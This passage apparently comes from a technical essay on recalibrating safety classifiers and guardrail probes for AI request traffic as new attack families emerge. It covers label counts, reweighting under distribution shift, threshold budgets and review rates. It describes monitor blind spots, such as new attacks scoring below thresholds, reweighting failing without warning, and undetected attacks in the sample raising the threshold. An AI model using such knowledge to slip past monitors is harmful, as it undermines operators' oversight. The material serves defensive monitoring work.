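*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) tested this with classifiers that label emotions in text. On one new dataset, about 50 random labels worked nearly as well as the full set. On a dataset with rare emotions, small random samples often contained no positive example, but 25 labels were enough if they included both classes. On a third dataset, more labels hardly reduced the error, so a lack of labels was not the main problem.

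Attacks are rare, so the operator will have to search for examples. The easiest to find score fairly high, and a calibration map fitted on them alone would overstate how highly the new family scores. Examples from a stratified audit need the same weights in the fit as in the estimate.

Earlier training on other tasks can further reduce the number of labels needed. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) trained a separate model to predict, from a few examples, how a language model's precision on exam questions varies with its confidence. With five examples, it reached the target precision 81% of the time. The test used mixtures of exam subjects, and a new attack family may differ much more from the known families.

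Kumar and colleagues describe a map whose remaining error is easier to check. They fit a smooth curve, such as Platt scaling, sort the results into bins of equal size, and use the curve's average in each bin as the output. With 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per class, this map's calibration error was 35% lower than when the observed rate in each bin was used instead.

Even a well-fitted map is correct only for the mix of attacks when it was fitted. In the three-band example, the right probability for the middle band is 0.53 when the new family makes up a tenth of attacks and 0.83 when it makes up half, so the operator has to refit the map as the new family spreads.

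Reweighting works very well when only prevalence changes, but it assumes that each class keeps its own distribution, and a new attack family changes the distribution of the attack class. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the share of positive cases rose from 50% to 80%, and weights estimated from unlabelled data restored nearly perfect calibration. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* shows that adjusting an existing calibration map for such a change takes far fewer new labels than fitting one from scratch. Both methods depend on the assumption of fixed class distributions, as does *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026).

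Weighting old cases by their resemblance to new traffic can fail without warning. Leong trained a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and calculated the weights from its output. For three of four safety classifiers, the old-versus-new classifier separated the two groups perfectly, so every old case got the same minimum weight and reweighting had no effect. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions first raised coverage by 33 points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma, but Leong measured these gains for only one kind of shift.

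A common check for bad weights, the effective sample size, would not detect this failure because it is largest when all the weights are equal. The operator should instead check how well the classifier separates old cases from new ones. If it separates them almost perfectly, the old data contain too few cases like the new ones.

**Routing by benign budget.** A budget threshold depends only on harmless scores, so an operator can reset it without labelled attacks. Probabilities are harder to repair without labels. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a proof that, for probes on updated models, no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every possible update. The paper's label-free repairs therefore target only the false-alarm rate.

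An operator who suspects a new attack family can also temporarily raise the share of requests reviewed from 1% to 5%. At ten million requests a day, that adds about 400,000 reviews a day. If ModernBERT is the scorer and one request in 1,000 is path traversal, the extra reviews would catch about 2,100 more attacks, or one per 190 reviews. Random review of closed cases would catch one per 1,500.

This works only if the scorer still ranks the new attacks above most harmless traffic, which the n-gram model did not do for path traversal. The sample used to set the threshold must also be nearly free of attacks, especially for small budgets. If one case in 1,000 in the sample is an unnoticed attack, a 5% threshold hardly changes, but such attacks could use up a 0.1% budget if they score high, pushing the threshold above any new family that scores lower.
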